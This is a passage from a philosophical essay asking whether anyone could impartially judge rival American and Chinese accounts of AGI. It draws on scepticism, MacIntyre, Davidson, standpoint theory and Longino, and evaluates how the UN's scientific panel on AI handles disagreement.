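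The passage about judges fits scepticism better than relativism in either translation. Chang Wuzi allows that one debater may be right and the other wrong, which a thorough relativist could not, but he worries that they cannot find out. The sceptical reading is also more useful for AGI, because whether the race account is right about how much being first matters does not depend on whether one asks in China or the West.

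### What a judge of AGI already believes

Suppose several governments ask an economist from Brazil whether AGI is a decisive threshold or one tool among many. She cannot answer without a theory of intelligence. If intelligence is a single general ability, a system with more of it than people will do better than they do at nearly everything, including building its own successor, and whoever leads might become impossible to catch. If it is instead a collection of skills that each need their own data, equipment and practice, AI will master drug design in one year and port logistics in another, and no single date will matter much.

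She also needs a theory of national power. If power comes mainly from weapons that rivals lack, a six-month lead could be frightening. If it comes from the productivity of millions of ordinary firms, a six-month lead matters little, because most firms take far longer than that to change how they work.

Suppose she tries to choose between these theories by looking at the evidence, and an AI system has just proved a difficult theorem. If intelligence is a single ability, the proof is important evidence about what the system will soon do elsewhere. If intelligence is a collection of skills, the proof is mostly evidence about mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and tells her little about whether the system could run a port. To decide how much weight to give the proof, she has to know how far mathematical ability carries over to other work, which is what the theories disagree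 about.

Her other options are ones that Sextus described. She could argue that AGI must be decisive because great powers are racing for it, but her reasoning is circular if she then explains the race by saying that AGI is decisive. Or she could simply assume that sole control of AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but an adviser in Beijing could assume the opposite with equal justification.

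Choosing a different judge would not help. A Pentagon strategist and a Chinese industrial planner would each bring their own side's theories. A computer scientist who thinks "AGI" is a confused concept would add a third position to the dispute. Someone who says that AGI is both a threshold and a tool could agree with both sides, but would have to choose between them when advising a government on what to fund. A language model, which some people might hope would be neutral, would also need theories of intelligence and power. Comparing positions, as Sen recommends, would improve the evidence, but someone would still have to decide what that evidence showed.

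### Traditions that fail by their own standards

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher, agreed that nobody can judge from outside all standards, but he did not think this meant rivals must argue forever. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he had claimed in *After Virtue* (1981) that people in modern societies use objective-sounding moral language to disguise arbitrary choices. He then had to explain how one person's reasons could be better than another's, which he did in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988).

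MacIntyre argued that standards of reasoning belong to traditions. He used "tradition" to mean an argument that people carry on over generations, partly about what counts as a good argument. A follower of Aristotle and a modern liberal may disagree about justice and about what would show that either of them is wrong. But in *Whose Justice?*, a review of MacIntyre's book, Richard Bernstein stresses that MacIntyre did not think rival traditions were sealed off from one another.

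Traditions are open to one another because a tradition can fail by its own standards. MacIntyre called this an epistemological crisis, and Trenery (2014) treats it as central to how MacIntyre ranked traditions. The methods that used to solve a tradition's problems stop working, and each attempted repair reveals new contradictions. Its members may find a way out with new ideas of their own. Or they may discover that a rival tradition can solve the problem and also explain why theirs was bound to get stuck on it. In that case, their own standards give them a reason to admit that the rival is better. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes changing sides under these conditions as a move toward greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

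Something like this could happen to either account of AGI. Suppose strategists who hold the race account predict that the first laboratory to pass a set of tests will pull away from the rest. One laboratory passes, and its rivals catch up within six months. The same thing happens with two successively harder sets of tests, and each time the strategists say the real threshold lies further on. Someone who holds the application account can explain this pattern by pointing out that methods spread quickly and that most of the benefit comes from use. A strategist in Washington could then give up the race account for reasons her own profession had taught her to respect.

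The opposite could also happen. If one country's AI systems improved their successors so fast that other countries couldn't keep up, however widely they spread older systems through their economies, planners in Beijing would need the idea of a threshold to explain why their plan had failed.

For this to work, somebody has to understand both accounts from the inside. MacIntyre thought that a person could learn a rival tradition as a "second first language", as a child would, by taking part in a way of life instead of translating from the language she already knows. She can then tell when something said in one language has no equivalent in the other. A translator who writes "AGI" wherever *tongyong rengong zhineng* occurs will misrepresent some Chinese plans for general-purpose software as plans for a race to AGI. Someone who has worked in both settings can usually tell which meaning the writer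 intends.

MacIntyre's bilingual person makes a judge who agrees with both sides more plausible. She cannot accept two conflicting conclusions, but she can master both sides' standards and tell each side how well it meets its own. Lai thinks Zhuangzi's sage does something similar by temporarily adopting one person's view and then another's. Unlike the sage, who never declares a winner, the bilingual person sometimes can.

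But both accounts might go on doing well by their own standards, and then she would have nothing to report. A government can also deny a crisis for years after its own analysts have noticed it. And a tradition that has defeated every rival it has met may still run into a crisis later.

### Could we recognize a wholly foreign way of thinking?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that a group of people could have a scheme of concepts entirely different from ours. The evidence for such a scheme would presumably be that we could not translate what they say. But to treat their noises as speech at all, we have to work out what they mean, and we can only do that by assuming that they share many of our beliefs. If a foreigner says a word whenever it rains, we guess that it means "rain" because we assume that he has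 noticed the weather. If we could find no shared beliefs, we would have no reason to think that he was talking.

Partial differences make sense only against this shared background, and even then it is often unclear whether people differ in their beliefs or in their words. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably sees where the mast is and uses the word "yawl" differently from you. Similarly, a Chinese official who says that *tongyong rengong zhineng* is already at work in factories probably means general-purpose AI, and an American would describe the machines the same way.

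Davidson's argument refutes the claim that Chinese and Americans cannot understand each other's views of AGI. The commentators in Global Times understood Amodei's essay well enough to criticize it. MacIntyre could answer that we may come to recognize a foreign idea by learning to use it, even when we cannot translate it, but he too thought that outsiders could learn it. Zhuangzi's argument, however, does not depend on a failure of understanding. The Confucians and the Mohists spoke the same language and knew what a funeral was and what it cost. People can share almost all their beliefs and still lack an agreed way to settle the question that divides them.

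### A biased judge can be right

Another reply is that a judge's earlier opinions do not make her verdict false. A doctor may be convinced that a boy has broken his wrist before she looks at it, and the wrist may still be broken. Likewise, the Pentagon strategist who has always believed that AGI will be decisive may turn out to be right.

She may even have a reliable way of judging without being able to prove that it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point against some interpreters of Sextus. The Epicureans, a rival school, held that perception is a standard of truth. If they were right, Sextus had that standard as long as he could perceive, whether or not he suspended judgment about it.

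This reply refutes the claim that no judge can be right about AGI. But the strategist still has to persuade someone in Beijing who does not share her theory of power. Each can claim to have reliable standards, and the fact that one of them is correct gives neither a reason to believe the other. As long as they disagree about the standards themselves, a judge still cannot justify a verdict to both of them using only what they both accept.

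### What about courts and science?

Courts close cases and scientists report results, which they could not do if every judge needed a further judge. The regress argument must therefore contain a mistake.

A sceptic can answer that courts stop the regress by authority. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. A litigant who loses there has to obey the ruling even if he believes, perhaps rightly, that the judges were wrong. Sextus did not object to such arrangements. He accepted that people cannot remain wholly inactive, and he lived by the laws and customs around him and by the skills he had learned.

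That is less comforting for AGI, because no court has authority over both the United States and China on the question. Following local custom would also leave an official in Washington racing and an official in Beijing spreading AI through factories, both untroubled. In *Can Skepticism be Politically Progressive?*, Lossau (2026) addresses the charge that scepticism makes people conformists. He finds a different attitude in Zhuangzi. A sceptic who sees her own perspective as one among many legitimate ones may, if she is compassionate, want to let others live according to their own natures. This might make the two officials more tolerant of each other's policies, but it would not settle whether a lead in AGI is dangerous.

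Scientists are a harder case for the sceptic, because they have settled disputes about the standard itself. In 1610 Galileo reported seeing moons around Jupiter, and some critics doubted the telescope. He could point it at distant ships and buildings, where anyone could later check what it had shown. One critic, Martin Horky, granted that it worked wonderfully on earth but insisted that it deceived people about the sky. Nobody could refute him by appealing to the telescope. But within about a year the astronomers of the Jesuit college in Rome had seen the moons through their own telescopes, and Horky's position became very hard to hold.

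A judge of AGI could try the same thing by testing theories of national power on electricity or the computer, whose outcomes both sides can see. Supporters of the race account may answer, as Horky did, that the test works on familiar things but fails on this one, since no earlier technology could do its own research. They may be right. Zhuangzi's argument explains why no outsider can overrule them today without taking a side. But the dispute over the telescope ended even though it had no neutral judge either.

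## The case that some positions see more than others

The dispute over Jupiter's moons ended because more astronomers got telescopes, and those with good ones were better placed to say what was there. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist scholars argued that social positions can give people a similar advantage. Their view, which they called standpoint theory, was that anyone who wants to understand a hierarchy should start from the lives of the people at the bottom, who often have to notice things that the people at the top can ignore.

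The idea goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that slavery can be understood better from the slave's position than from the master's. A master can enjoy his dinner without knowing how it reached the table, while the slave has to know both the cooking and the master's moods. Marx, Engels and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács made a similar argument about workers and factory owners. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted the Marxist argument for women. She added that exploited people do not automatically see what causes their troubles, and that they have to achieve a standpoint by organizing and studying their situation together.

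Standpoint theory combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes an example by Terri Elliot that helps to separate them. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance. Another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a great stack of stairs with no ramp. What each of them notices depends on their situation, and the first claim is that this is true of all knowledge. The second is that some situations give people an advantage on some questions. The woman in the wheelchair is the better judge of whether the building is accessible, but not of whether its roof leaks. The third is that a standpoint takes work to reach. To get from "I can't get in" to "architects here design for people who can walk", she probably has to compare experiences with people who couldn't get into other buildings.

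The sceptics in the previous section could accept the first claim and reject the second. Critics often attack the cruder views that all women think alike or that the oppressed are always right. The philosopher Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either view.

### Haraway on seeing from nowhere

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, made the best-known attack on the detached view in *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), where she called it the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples was a book for the centenary of the National Geographic Society. Technicians had assembled its pictures of the outer planets from digital signals and enhanced the colors, but the book let readers feel that they were simply looking at the planets. Haraway did not conclude that the pictures were false.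 An insect's eye, a dog's nose and a space probe each pick up some things and miss others, and people can learn what a particular instrument misses.

An analyst in Washington may accurately count Chinese data centers on satellite photographs. But the decision to look for data centers rather than halls where robots practice folding laundry was based on a theory about where AGI will come from.

Haraway thought relativists made the same mistake as people who claim to see everything. She called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Someone who says that Washington and Beijing each have their own truth about AGI avoids checking either account. Haraway also warned against romanticizing the view from below. Oppressed people can misunderstand their own situation, and well-placed writers can claim to speak for them.

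Her attack applies to an analyst who has stepped back once or twice and then presents the result as if it came from nobody in particular. It does not refute Nagel, who thought people could become detached only by degrees.

### Collins and the outsider within

In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins explained how a low position can become an advantage. She began with the Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They knew these families intimately but could never belong to them. Another sociologist, Judith Rollins, took such jobs for six months for her research. Once, while she was eating lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

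Collins argued that Black women who became sociologists were in a similar position. Only 21 of the 145 Black sociologists who earned doctorates between 1945 and 1972 were women. Black women in the profession had learned its theories, but they also knew from their own lives that some were wrong. The literature either left Black women out or described them as domineering "matriarchs", and they did not recognize themselves or their mothers in that description. When white feminists generalized about women, Black women sociologists asked which women they meant.

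Collins cites Mannheim, who also valued intellectuals on the margins. But Mannheim's intellectuals owed their wide view mainly to their education, whereas the women Collins describes saw further because their education clashed with what they already knew.

### Harding's strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) that ordinary scientific methods missed such errors because they work well only against values on which researchers differ. When several teams repeat an experiment, one team's prejudice shows up because the others get a different result. If every team has the same prejudice, the results agree and everyone feels reassured. Because the methods test hypotheses that somebody has already chosen, they also give researchers little help in noticing questions nobody has asked.

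Suppose ten American institutes all estimate that Chinese AI is about seven months behind. If all ten measured the gap by how well models write software, their agreement is little evidence of who leads in robots.

Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine their subject. She thought they could do this thoroughly only by starting from the lives of people whom their profession had left out. Researchers take their questions from these lives but may find the answers elsewhere. The sociologist Dorothy Smith, for example, started from housework. She asked why women did most of it, and found part of the answer in the lives of professional men, who could spend their days on abstract ideas because somebody else cooked and cleaned. Anyone can start this way. Harding's example is Hegel, who analysed the relation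 between master and slave from the slave's position, though he was not a slave himself.

In a later article, *Strong objectivity* (Harding, 1995), she argued that neutrality can even hinder objectivity. If distorting interests shaped a project from the start, a researcher who stays neutral about them leaves them in place.

Archaeology offers some evidence that newcomers can change a field's questions. Wylie describes how, as more women entered the profession, they drew attention to neglected questions about women and gender in almost every area of research. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. They had not achieved a feminist standpoint in Hartsock's sense, but their position still helped them. Hartsock may have been too strict about how much political work people need to do before they see something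 new.

### What each country sees of the other

The ten institutes are invented, but Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks real analysts make this kind of mistake. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that each country pictures AGI in terms of the resources it already has. American laboratories have plenty of chips and expect AGI to come from software, through recursive self-improvement.

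China has fewer advanced chips and an enormous manufacturing base, and many of its leading scientists expect human-level intelligence to need a body. In their version of self-improvement, a system takes in images and sound as well as text, predicts what an action will do, carries it out through a robot, and learns from the result. Local governments have paid for boot camps in which hundreds of robots practice everyday tasks, partly under human remote control. This approach is much slower, but it depends less on chips.

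An American who assumes that AGI will come from software can misread China in two ways. He may see Chinese robots as just factory automation, although some of the scientists behind them think they are the road to AGI. He may also listen for Chinese talk of recursive self-improvement and worry less when he hears none. Qian gives two examples that this American would miss. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of its own work back into its training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The following February, MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

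Qian also reports that China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* separately from "general-purpose large models", so a translator can no longer assume that the phrase has its milder meaning. But the plan's executive summary omits AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

Qian concludes that neither country is well placed to recognize what the other is building, but gives detailed examples only of Western mistakes. Chinese readers could also make mistakes. For example, someone in Beijing who shares Zhu Songchun's suspicion of the American account of AGI might wrongly dismiss Amodei's report of recursive self-improvement as just another part of that account.

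Resources do not fully determine what people believe. DeepSeek has shown little interest in robots, and Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, focuses on coding agents, though both face the same chip shortage. Google DeepMind builds models of the physical world despite having plenty of chips. A convenient belief can also be true, and intelligence may need a body even if Chinese scientists have an extra reason to hope so.

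### Who would be well placed to judge

If some people can see more of both accounts than others, the obvious candidates are bilingual researchers who have worked in both countries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori, who had to learn English to survive colonization, while the colonizers could manage without learning Māori. The imbalance in AI is milder. Chinese researchers have to read English to follow their field, while few of their American colleagues have to read Chinese. An engineer who has worked in Shanghai and then in San Francisco might notice that both her teams were automating their own research, but only one called it a step toward AGI.

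But the women Collins wrote about were at the bottom of the households they observed, whereas she is probably among the best-paid people in either city. She can learn from her two jobs where the laboratories' assumptions clash, but not what both overlook. Collins also borrowed the German sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that people confide in strangers. An engineer with ties to both countries may instead find that each side suspects her of working for the other. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned that people who live in two worlds often cope by hiding part of themselves in each. The engineer could spend years talking about the race when she is in San Francisco and about applications when she is in Shanghai, and never compare the two.

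Analysts in third countries have less to hide. An Australian writer for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, compared Western and Chinese stories about AI after talking to 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals. Doctors and teachers described colleagues who quietly used AI tools without knowing whether their employers allowed it. The writer blamed Western governments for treating AI mainly as a risk, whereas China presents it as a national mission. A Washington strategist concerned with which country would reach AGI first would probably not have asked about this.

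But Australia is a position too. The writer's "West" consists of a 2022 White House document on rights, the European Union's AI Act and Australia's scattered regulators. It leaves out the American officials who talk about winning a race. Somebody who worries that Australian hospitals are adopting AI too slowly will naturally notice the West's caution first.

Third countries also differ among themselves. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Imagining AI*, edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, has 25 chapters, each on how a particular region or culture imagines intelligent machines. Its sources range from ancient philosophy to science fiction and policy documents. Such variety makes it hard to believe that there is one outside view of the United States and China. Harding would also ask who chose the book's question. Two charitable foundations and DeepMind's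 ethics unit gave money to the project behind it. People in some of the regions covered might have preferred to discuss who will own the machines, though the funding does not discredit the book.

People in the Global South who use both countries' systems and control neither fit standpoint theory best. The hospital manager in Lagos who planned to use a cheap Chinese model may keep her patients' records with an American cloud company. She has to understand both suppliers, though they don't have to understand her. When Americans warn that the winner of the race will dominate everyone else, she can ask how that would differ from now, when foreign companies can already cut her off. When Chinese officials promise that AI will benefit all humanity, she can ask whether she could take her records and leave. Both sides would then have to explain what domination and benefit mean for someone who is not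 their rival.

The Lagos manager's experience will not tell her whether AGI is near. Narayan pointed out that oppressed people often know in detail how their oppression works from day to day but lack the information to explain its causes. Wylie applies this to workers in Mexico's export factories. They know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but may have no way to learn why the company moved there from West Virginia or whether it will move on to Indonesia. The manager in Lagos similarly lacks information about laboratories she will never visit. "The Global South" also includes both the minister who buys a surveillance system and the man its cameras follow. The minister is more likely to get any seat that an international panel reserves for their region.

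All three candidates are outsiders to at least one of the two countries. The Marxist roots of standpoint theory suggest looking inside each country as well. A worker who guides a robot by remote control in a Chinese boot camp knows how often it drops a cup, and a junior programmer in California who repairs AI-written code knows which mistakes the AI keeps making. Neither could say much about the balance of power, but a judge who wanted to know how well these systems work should talk to both before reading either government's claims.

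### When two outsiders disagree

Suppose two engineers have each worked in both countries, and one concludes that China is quietly racing to AGI while the other concludes that it is not. At least one of them is wrong, so even if their position gives them an advantage in judging the question, it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Standpoint theorists expect such disagreements. Collins thought Black women shared certain themes but expressed them differently according to class, region, age and sexual orientation. Harding wrote that feminist knowledge began from many lives, some of them in conflict. A good position makes it easier to find evidence and ask useful questions, but the answers still have to pass the usual tests. Wylie lists several, including fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power, and adds that nobody can maximize all of them at once. If one engineer knows a single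 company thoroughly and the other has thinner evidence about twenty, the first is the better guide to that company but the second is probably the better guide to China.

The philosopher Helen Longino and the political theorist Susan Hekman saw a deeper problem. Standpoint theorists say nobody can judge from a neutral position, but they also say some standpoints are better than others. If they make that judgment from their own standpoint, it is not clear why anyone else should accept it. Philosophers call this the bias paradox.

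Kristina Rolin replied in 2006 that the paradox arises only if the standards for comparing standpoints have to rest on foundations that belong to no social position. She thought people could use standards they are entitled to take for granted in a particular context, though they may have to defend any of them when the context changes. Rebecca Kukla argued the same year that a person's social position can help justify what she claims to see, because some features of the world are easier to perceive from certain positions. The woman in the wheelchair does not need a neutral judge to confirm that there are stairs, because anyone who doubts her can sit in the chair and try to get in.

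Rolin's reply works well where the two sides already share a standard. Both engineers, for example, would accept a company's training records as evidence of what it trained. The reply works less well for the Brazilian economist's question of what a six-month lead is worth, because the standards for answering it are in dispute.

### When a government claims the standpoint

A Chinese official might try to use standpoint theory to support his government's view. He could say that China is the weaker party, because foreign powers once humiliated it and American controls now limit the chips it can buy. He could then argue that everyone should start from China's view, and that its government expresses that view.

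He would be partly right. Engineers in Shenzhen are better placed than officials in Washington to know how the controls have affected their work. But a government that is weaker than a foreign rival may still have great power over people at home, as China's does over the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Harding wanted researchers to start from everyone a hierarchy marginalizes, so the foreign ministry's view would not be enough for her. People also cannot achieve a standpoint if their government punishes them for organizing and criticizing it. Americans should face similar questions, so when Mike Johnson defends the country's edge, someone should ask which Americans have benefited from it.

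The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong worried about a related misuse of cultural difference. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), he explained that people with bad intentions can excuse violating an ethical value in two ways. They can claim that the local culture lacks the value, for instance that people there do not care about privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as a belief that the state ought to intervene. Wong still argued that defenders of human rights in AI have to take cultural values into account, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

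The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, shares Wong's worry and favors ongoing dialogue between cultures over a list of principles fixed in advance. He doubts such dialogue can go far while nationalism is strong. He notes that American and European officials bring up human rights as part of their competition with China, and that China responds by appealing to social stability.

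Standpoint theorists have a good reply to the people Wong had in mind. Harding observed that relativism often appeals to dominant groups, because they no longer have to answer their critics once they grant them a truth of their own. Standpoint theorists can ask who in a culture says that it does not value privacy. If the officials who run the cameras say so, that is weak evidence of what the people being watched value. Those people may agree, since many may care more about crime than about being watched, but a judge can find out only if they can answer without fear.

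## The case that impartiality belongs to procedures

Helen Longino, who raised the bias paradox against standpoint theory, proposed an account of objectivity that needs no specially placed judge, neutral or otherwise. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that objectivity is a property of communities. A community can be more or less objective depending on how its members criticize one another, even if they are all biased.

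Longino argued that the same evidence can support different theories, depending on what researchers assume. Archaeologists have found stones that early humans chipped into tools. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took them for hunting gear, while those who assumed that women's gathering drove it took them for tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, much as the AI system's proof fit both of the Brazilian economist's theories of intelligence. Like Harding, Longino thought that colleagues rarely notice an assumption they all share, so she wanted them to have critics who don't share it.

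### Longino's four conditions

Suppose a strategist in Washington publishes a paper arguing that a six-month lead in AGI would be decisive. Longino's first condition is that the strategist's community has venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and gives critics much the same credit as people who publish new findings. If the strategist's journal publishes only forecasts, other researchers will have little reason to spend a month checking hers.

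The next condition is uptake. The strategist has to answer her critics, though she doesn't have to recant, and the community's beliefs have to change over time in response to criticism. A ministry that invites public comments but files them unread provides a venue for criticism without uptake.

Critics and authors also need some shared standards. A critic in Beijing has to appeal to something the strategist accepts, such as the principle that a theory becomes less credible when its predictions fail. They don't have to share every standard, and anyone may criticize the standards themselves.

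Longino first called the last condition equality of intellectual authority. It requires agreement to come from argument, not from political or economic power. Her example of a violation was the Soviet Union, where the state backed Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity and geneticists who disagreed lost their jobs, and some of them their lives. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she renamed it "tempered" equality, because people differ in how much they know. A geneticist may discount a novelist's opinion about chromosomes, but not because the novelist is poor or foreign.

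None of this requires a neutral person. When two children share a cake, a parent can let one cut and the other choose, and the shares come out about equal however greedy the children are. Criticism can work in a similar way. The strategist may want the United States to win, and her critic may want Washington to lift its chip controls. If he finds a mistake in her reasoning, it is a mistake whatever his motive, and wanting the controls lifted gave him a reason to look for it. Zhuangzi's endless line of judges becomes less worrying, because nobody has to give a final verdict. The community holds its current view until somebody finds a mistake in it.

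A community may meet all four conditions and still be wrong if nobody in it doubts some shared assumption, which is why Longino wanted communities to seek out dissenting views. A community must then decide which dissenters to let in. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research meant to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. A defender of Longino can say that such critics deserve a hearing but not an endless one, because the uptake condition applies to them too. If they keep repeating an objection without responding to the answers others have given, they have stopped taking part in the discussion.

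Somebody also has to judge whether a community meets the conditions, but that is easier than judging the accounts themselves. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still check whether a body publishes dissent and replies to it.

### How the UN built its panel

The United Nations has tried to build something like such a community for AI. The General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote on August 26, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and reports every year, but may not prescribe policy.

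According to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended 40 of the applicants. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. One of the 40 is Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who doubted that dialogue between cultures could go far while nationalism was strong.

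Approving such a list would normally be a formality, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote. The UN's official summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American representative, who called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

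China's representative wanted the panel to make capacity-building its "core issue", which means helping poorer countries train people and obtain equipment. He also asked it to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China had given similar reasons through the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries with which it negotiates at the UN. When the Assembly founded the panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the bloc and called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that he also stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency.

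The American objection drew on the race account and the Chinese requests drew on the application account, but neither representative addressed how 40 scientists should weigh conflicting evidence. The British representative addressed this by asking the scientists to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

### What the panel wrote about disagreement and AGI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. It held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report on July 1. The panel (2026) describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Its members declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (they presumably meant "unanimous") and add that no member has to endorse every point. But the report contains no minority statements, so readers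 cannot tell which findings the members disagreed about.

The members are much more open about disagreements among other researchers. They report that some economists expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. They cite both an American study, in which employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect. They also list questions they cannot yet answer confidently, including how much AI would help someone create a pandemic.

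Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and one of the panel's two co-chairs, briefed the General Assembly in June on how the panel reached agreement. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, she says that national differences were not the hardest part and that members agreed easily on most issues. But she also says that consensus has a drawback, because 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". She tells governments that they will receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

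A floor is useful to an official who wants to know what hardly anybody disputes, but she can't learn from it whether thirty members wanted a stronger warning or only three. Ressa also spoke as if every member whose view was left out had found the report too mild. The view of any member who found it too alarming would have been left out in the same way.

The members mention AGI once, when describing how the meaning of "AI" has changed, and do not define it. Much of the report resembles the application account. The members compare AI with electricity, which took decades to clearly raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. A diagram shows technology leading to economic results through access, adoption and diffusion. Other passages are closer to what Amodei fears. The members note that AI already writes much of its developers' code, that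 some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and that agents may improve themselves in the long term.

The panel's members do not ask whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. In part they couldn't, because the General Assembly confined the panel to the non-military domain, which excludes the race account's step from economic to military superiority. They do warn of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries, but they treat racing as a danger without examining the case for it. A delegate trying to decide which account is right would learn a good deal about the facts both sides use but very little about the point on which they differ.

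### How the panel does on each condition

Panel members had good opportunities to criticize one another. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and other co-chair, told the General Assembly that the panel had formed seven working groups. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the people who ran the groups had no extra say. Outsiders had less opportunity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended that working groups release their reports as preliminary drafts, but Bengio said only that the panel might consult outside experts later. Because the July report is preliminary, critics can treat it as a draft of the next one, due in 2027.

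That next report will be the first real test of uptake, and the panel already has a specific criticism to answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working toward "human-defined objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks policymakers who start from this definition will overlook the people who build AI. He thinks it reflects Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect.

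Salvaggio is right about the wording, though the OECD had already dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The panel members do mention the builders elsewhere, pointing out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Nobody outside the panel can check whether Bengio shaped the definition, because the panel has not published a record of how it was drafted. The members could satisfy Longino's condition by putting the builders back into the definition or explaining why they left them out, but not by publishing the same sentence again without comment.

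Ressa told the Assembly that science had given the members a common language. Their shared standards cover what counts as a good study, but not what to do when two good studies conflict or when six of the 40 members disagree with the rest. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains why nobody had settled this in advance. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had negotiated over AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. He writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution to get the matter through and left the panel to invent its own procedures.

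A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers still could not see those procedures. They ask how the members chose their priorities, what counted as consensus and what happened to minority views. They also point out that the members criticize AI companies for testing their own products but rely heavily on evidence from the companies and people close to them. Readers need to know how the panel corrected for that.

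The UN panel could have adopted written rules, as the UK government had published principles for an earlier international report on AI safety, which Bengio also chaired. Those principles require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views. The UN panel had about three months to write its report. That may explain why it had no such rules in July, but it would not excuse their absence in 2027.

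The panel's record on equality of authority is mixed. The limit on nationalities works well, since a member from Cabo Verde has the same single seat as one from the United Kingdom, and neither the United States nor China can dominate the membership. Money is a greater worry. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Four people cannot outvote 36, and they probably know things that the others need to hear. But industry also pays for much AI research, so it influences the panel through the studies that all the members read as well as through these four members.

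Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, paid for the panel's work. Tucker and colleagues found that the report didn't include the amounts or conditions of this funding, or declarations of members' interests. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Their own article, by contrast with the report, discloses that one of them sat on the UN body that first recommended the panel, and that the magazine's publisher has also taken Omidyar money.

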